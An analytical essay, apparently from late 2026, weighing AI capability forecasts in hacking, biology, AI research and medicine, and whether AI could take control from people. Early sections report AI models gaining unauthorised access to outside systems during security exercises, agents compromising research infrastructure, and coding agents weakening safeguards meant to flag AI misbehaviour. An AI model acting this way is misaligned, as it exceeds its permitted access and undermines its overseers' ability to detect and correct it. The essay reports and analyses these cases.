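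In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four more incidents it found in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. All four exercises came from the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. This false information makes the incidents less damning than the AISI one, but they still show that the models could get into real systems that nobody had prepared as targets.

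A developer can easily miss such an incident. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, including one that contained the fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a useful rate of misbehaviour, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything.

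Incidents at OpenAI connect hacking with AI research. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In October, EconoTimes reports, the company disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. An agent that works on AI development can do this without great hacking skill because it already has access to the code. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage covers the same combination of moderate ability and extensive access.

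### Measuring hacking skill itself

Accidents are a poor way to compare models' abilities because they happen to whichever model is running. Epoch AI instead combines scores on security tests into an index of hacking skill. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored about the same in October as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

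This gap matters for the forecast of large-scale cyberattacks because a company can monitor the users of a closed model and refuse their requests, but can't do either once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. OpenAI judged in September that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would reach that level in about March or April 2027. Defenders would have until then to find and fix the flaws such a model could exploit. The estimate is rough because scores on exercises don't translate exactly into success against well-defended networks, and the gap may change.

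The measurements already affect what companies do. On 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking ability, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers used more for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A precaution against a dangerous skill can slow work on one model without slowing AI research much overall.

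Hacking skill also covers different kinds of work. Breaking into a network often involves finding mistakes in software, while breaking a cipher requires new mathematics. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had made advances in the mathematics of breaking ciphers. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* concerns weaknesses in the methods that keep data secret. The companies had already reported these weaknesses to the US government, and said that they posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

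The secrecy is sensible, but it keeps outsiders from working out yet how many systems are at risk or how long it would take to replace the weak methods. A network test wouldn't have revealed this danger, because a model could be mediocre at breaking into computers and still find a mathematical flaw that weakened security everywhere.

### A randomised trial in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial which, unlike the evidence discussed so far, directly compared people who had AI help with similar people who didn't. Among 153 novices working in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

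This design is the best one described here for finding out what AI causes. Chance decides who gets the help, so the groups should be similar in other ways, whereas the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents in March and October may have differed. The trial also tested people doing physical work, which matters because a model that answers biology questions very well may be of little use to someone who can't handle the equipment.

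But a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the help was useless, because a trial of this size can miss a substantial effect on a difficult task that few novices complete. Suppose each group had 75 people and 5 succeeded without AI. If AI doubled that to 10, the difference would still be small enough to put down to chance. The AI group would need about 13 successes for the difference to be significant by the usual standard.

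The models in the trial were also more than a year old by the end of 2026. The trial does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help people with basic training make a known weapon, because the two findings concern different models and different people. Trials take a long time to run and publish, so the most reliable evidence tends to be about models that developers have already replaced. For the newest models, a company has to rely on quicker and less conclusive tests.

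### Many skills under one name

"AI research" is a much narrower term than "general intelligence", but it still covers many skills. Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each, on a scale from 0 to 5. The tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI used these groups to sort its agents' work. In January, the agents mainly wrote code. By August they were also giving a lot of technical help and watching training runs, but still did very little high-level planning.

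Epoch AI also tried to automate its own work, Mantell and Stewart report. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models couldn't yet replace its staff. Over the previous six months, the best models had gone from struggling with a hard strategy video game to winning more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty. Their success at planning in the game evidently didn't make them good enough at planning and writing research.

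A critic of the AGI concept could object that the restated forecasts have the same fault as the original ones. If "AI research" consists of sixty tasks, someone has to choose how much each task counts, and nobody has shown that performance on them improves together. Models' scores on different benchmarks do tend to rise together, but OpenAI's agents still succeeded three times as often at one engineering job as at another.

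The objection is weaker here because AI research has a product, which is better models. If a hundred times more code doesn't lead to better models, then writing code wasn't what held the research back, however the tasks are weighted. OpenAI makes a similar point when it warns that a failure at any stage can hold up the whole process, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time. People can also check the results of hacking, since an attacker either gets into a system or doesn't. General intelligence has no single product like this, so choosing weights for it is much harder.

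Forecasters can therefore say which missing skill they think is holding AI research back and what would show that it no longer is. The obvious candidate now is judging research ideas. If agents matched new human methods in tests like Epoch AI's, and satisfied the original authors in a larger set of shadow evaluations, the forecast of runaway progress would become much more plausible. If agents kept failing while companies' progress kept accelerating, that would suggest that this judgement matters less than critics of the forecast believe, or that people can supply enough of it.

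## Whether forecasts of abundance can do without AGI

Hopeful forecasters can drop the word AGI too, and one of the most prominent has already done so. Anthropic's Dario Amodei described what could go right with AI in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a footnote he calls AGI an imprecise term that has gathered hype and "sci-fi baggage". He writes of "powerful AI" instead and defines it by a list of abilities:

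- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can do whatever a person working remotely can do, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and does it better than the most capable people.
- It can work on a task by itself for hours, days or weeks.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
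- Its owner can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is AGI under another name, and a higher standard than many definitions of AGI set. In another footnote, he defines intelligence as a general problem-solving capability and defers the debate over whether any such single thing exists. His forecast doesn't depend on the answer, because he allows some of the copies to specialise, and a large enough collection of specialists could do the same work if together they covered nearly every speciality.

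Amodei also writes about "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a task. In his discussion of biology, the quantity he considers is mostly the number of researchers, though the phrase suggests an amount of intelligence. Someone who thinks intelligence has many dimensions can still ask what would happen if biology had ten times as many excellent scientists.

### The medical forecast, restated

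Without the term "powerful AI", Amodei's forecast for medicine needs five premises:

1. AI systems can do nearly everything a research biologist does, including deciding which experiments are worth running.
2. Laboratories, robots and human staff can carry out the experiments fast enough.
3. Major discoveries then come about ten times as often.
4. Companies and regulators turn the discoveries into treatments within a few years.
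5. Patients can get the treatments and are willing to take them.

If all this happens, Amodei expects biology to progress as much in 5 to 10 years as it would in 50 to 100 with biologists alone. His examples include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years.

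To reach the cancer figure, AI would have to do more than compress a century of progress at the current rate. Amodei notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by about 87% in a century (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13), and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years.

Amodei's later statements are bolder. In the 2024 essay, the five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. In September 2026, after Anthropic's Claude had found a possible new gene-editing mechanism, he said that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026). According to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), he made this conditional on people applying AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

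In November he went further in a video for investors, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*. Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. In the essay, he had promised only better treatment for heart disease and expected some rare cancers to persist. Later in November, after Anthropic's shares began trading, he was more cautious. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reports him saying, "At this point, all we have are early results," and adding that experiments and clinical trials would still take time.

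### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

In The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that a superintelligence could not quickly solve our biggest problems. He uses "thinkism" to mean the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Biologists have to run experiments, many of which give contradictory results that require more experiments, and the work can go no faster than the processes in living cells. Likewise, he says, no AI could work out a practical fusion reactor in a day from the records of past nuclear experiments, and physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

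Simulations help, but Kelly thinks they have limits. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and one that included every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. Researchers also have to check simulations against real results, which still take as long to get.

This objection doesn't depend on Kelly's case against a single dimension of intelligence. If intelligence were a single quantity and a machine had a vast amount of it, cells would still divide at the same rate. So thinkism is a problem for forecasts of abundance even if AGI is a coherent concept. Kelly accepts that AI will significantly speed up discovery, and denies only that breakthroughs will follow within the hour, day or year that a smarter-than-human machine appears.

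### Amodei's reply

Amodei agrees with much of this. *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cell cultures take days or weeks to grow |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them |
| Inherent complexity | In a chaotic system, vastly more computing power extends predictions only slightly |
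| People | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials |
| Laws of physics | Nothing travels faster than light |

Amodei and Kelly disagree about how tight these limits are. Amodei pictures AI as a "virtual biologist" that invents new methods and directs experiments, rather than a tool for analysing data, so it could look for ways around the limits, such as learning from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals.

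Amodei argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually of a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks more talented researchers could make these discoveries ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI systems could work on many at once. He doubts a hundredfold speed-up is possible, because some experiments can't begin until others have produced results.

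The CRISPR example shows that a valuable discovery can go unnoticed for decades. It is weaker evidence that smarter researchers would have noticed this one, because we know only in hindsight which oddity of bacteria was worth pursuing. In September, for example, about 950 Claude agents searched a huge DNA database and, mostly on their own, found a set of enzymes that resembles CRISPR (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*). Anthropic's experts don't know what the enzymes do, so nobody can yet say whether they will be useful.

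### Seven years or one

The sharpest disagreement is about clinical trials. Ruxandra Teslo, in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026), says that trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools became far more powerful, although the decline seems to have eased in the last ten years. Teslo also points to "baby KJ", an infant whom doctors saved with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. The scientists know how to do the same for another child, but manufacturing costs make it hard.

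Amodei has suggested that clinical trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. He reasons that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. Teslo criticises the one-year suggestion in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

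Statistics partly support him. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug with five times the effect takes about one twenty-fifth as many. But a smaller trial isn't always shorter. To test whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait long enough for untreated patients to become ill. Amodei likewise concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan and not know it for years.

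How much AI could speed up drug development depends heavily on whether trials also get shorter. Suppose a drug takes three years in the laboratory and seven in trials. If AI did the laboratory work instantly but trials stayed as they are, the total would fall from ten years to seven, making development only about 1.4 times as fast. If trials also shrank to one year, development would be ten times as fast.

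Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article that calls Amodei's ten-year promise impossible because nobody can skip seven years of human testing. This goes a little too far, since a drug that entered trials before November 2029 could be ready before November 2036. But if it failed, there would be no time for a second attempt. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientist, aims more modestly to double the number of promising drugs that the company successfully tests in late-stage studies.

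### Ten equal steps

One slow stage can hold back any long project, just as it can hold back automated AI research. If AI makes nine of a project's ten equal steps a hundred times faster and leaves one at human pace, the whole project runs only about 9.2 times faster. The table compares this with other possibilities, assuming the steps must happen in order and each takes people a year.

| Effect of AI on the ten steps | Total time | Speed-up |
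|---|---|---|
| Nine steps 100 times faster, one unchanged | 1.09 years | 9.2 times |
| Nine steps 1,000 times faster, one unchanged | 1.01 years | 9.9 times |
| Eight steps 100 times faster, two unchanged | 2.08 years | 4.8 times |
| Nine steps 100 times faster, one twice as fast | 0.59 years | 16.9 times |
| All ten steps 10 times faster | 1 year | 10 times |

Doubling the speed of the slowest step nearly doubles the speed of the whole process, while making AI ten times better at what it already does well barely helps. Breadth therefore matters a great deal to forecasts of abundance, because a system that is fairly good at every step speeds up the process more than one that is brilliant at nine steps and useless at the tenth. In the tests of original AI research, for example, the agents wrote good code but chose poor research directions, so people would still have to choose the directions.

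The calculation shows how long one project takes but leaves out how many can run at once. If companies tested ten times as many drugs in parallel, new treatments could eventually arrive ten times as often, even though each still spent seven years in trials. Amodei relies on this kind of parallel work. A hundred extra drugs would cost more than $100 billion at Teslo's figure, and each trial would need its own patients. But parallel work means that a slow step delays abundance without necessarily preventing it.

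Beyond medicine, the forecast depends on other steps that AI might not speed up. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He calls economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world a "dream scenario". At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa's income of about $2,000 per person would reach roughly $12,400 in ten years if the population stayed the same. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, because both sides in a conflict can use it.

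Amodei's comments on work follow the same logic as the ten steps. As long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, he expects the other 10% to expand until it employs almost everyone. That would be good for workers, but it also means an economy in which nobody needs to work requires AI to do nearly everything.

### When one skill is enough for harm

Some harms, by contrast, depend on an AI system's strongest skill. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview proved that AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He also put powerful AI a year or two away, if current trends continued. By his own account, then, one skill became dangerous before AI had all the abilities his medical forecast depends on. An attacker also has fewer steps to complete than a drug company, because an attack needs no proof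 of safety or regulatory approval.

But many harms also need a long chain of steps. Building a biological weapon takes skilled laboratory work, and AI help made no significant difference to the novices in the randomised biology trial. Taking control from humanity would require far more. Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), repeats the definition of powerful AI from *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes that such a "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. His hopes and worst fears therefore depend on the same broad list of abilities.

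A gap in that list would matter more to the takeover than to the cures. Most people want medical research to succeed, so if AI couldn't do one step, they would do it themselves, and the cures would only be delayed. In a struggle for control, people would exploit the gap. They could also withhold access in advance, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. A takeover may therefore require a wider range of abilities than curing cancer does.

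### Large benefits from narrow strength

Benefits don't always need breadth either, as two mathematical results from 2026 illustrate. One is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

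The other result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. By July, a counterexample from work with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

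Thinkism is close to the truth in mathematics. Nearly all the work is thinking, and a computer can often check the answer, so nobody has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. The models behind these results have many other skills, but the results would have been just as valuable if the models had none. Still, before a proof that fluid equations can blow up could lead to a better aircraft or a cheaper power station, engineers would have to find a use for it, then build and test something.

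AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, comes closer to a practical benefit. Amodei calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain, and its creators won a Nobel Prize for it. But drugs developed from its predictions still have to go through trials.

### Whether both forecasts lose equally

The table sorts the hopeful and fearful forecasts by how many different abilities AI would need for each to come true, and by what would happen if it lacked one. Critics who reject the concept of AGI tend to assume instead that if one kind of forecast fails, so does the other.

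| Forecast | Range of abilities | Effect of one missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Crippling cyberattacks | Narrow | None, unless it is part of hacking |
| Solutions to major mathematical problems | Narrow | None, unless it is part of mathematics |
| Most diseases cured within a decade | Broad | People fill the gap, but the forecast may miss its date |
| An economy that needs no human work | Very broad | People keep working |
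| AI systems take control from people | Very broad | People exploit the gap, and the attempt may fail |

A proof that intelligence isn't a single quantity would not change any row of this table, because a collection of specialised systems could supply the abilities needed. A stronger claim, that AI will keep serious weaknesses for decades, would make both an economy without human work and a takeover by AI much less likely. It would also make Amodei's ten-year promise very unlikely to be kept, though most diseases might still be cured eventually. It would do little to reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

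So doubts about generality weaken forecasts of abundance more than forecasts of catastrophe, but only if "catastrophe" includes disasters well short of extinction. A single cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid for months would be a catastrophe, while a single proof or cure would fall far short of abundance. The critics are closer to being right about forecasts of human extinction through an AI takeover, since these require AI with at least as broad a range of abilities as forecasts of abundance do.
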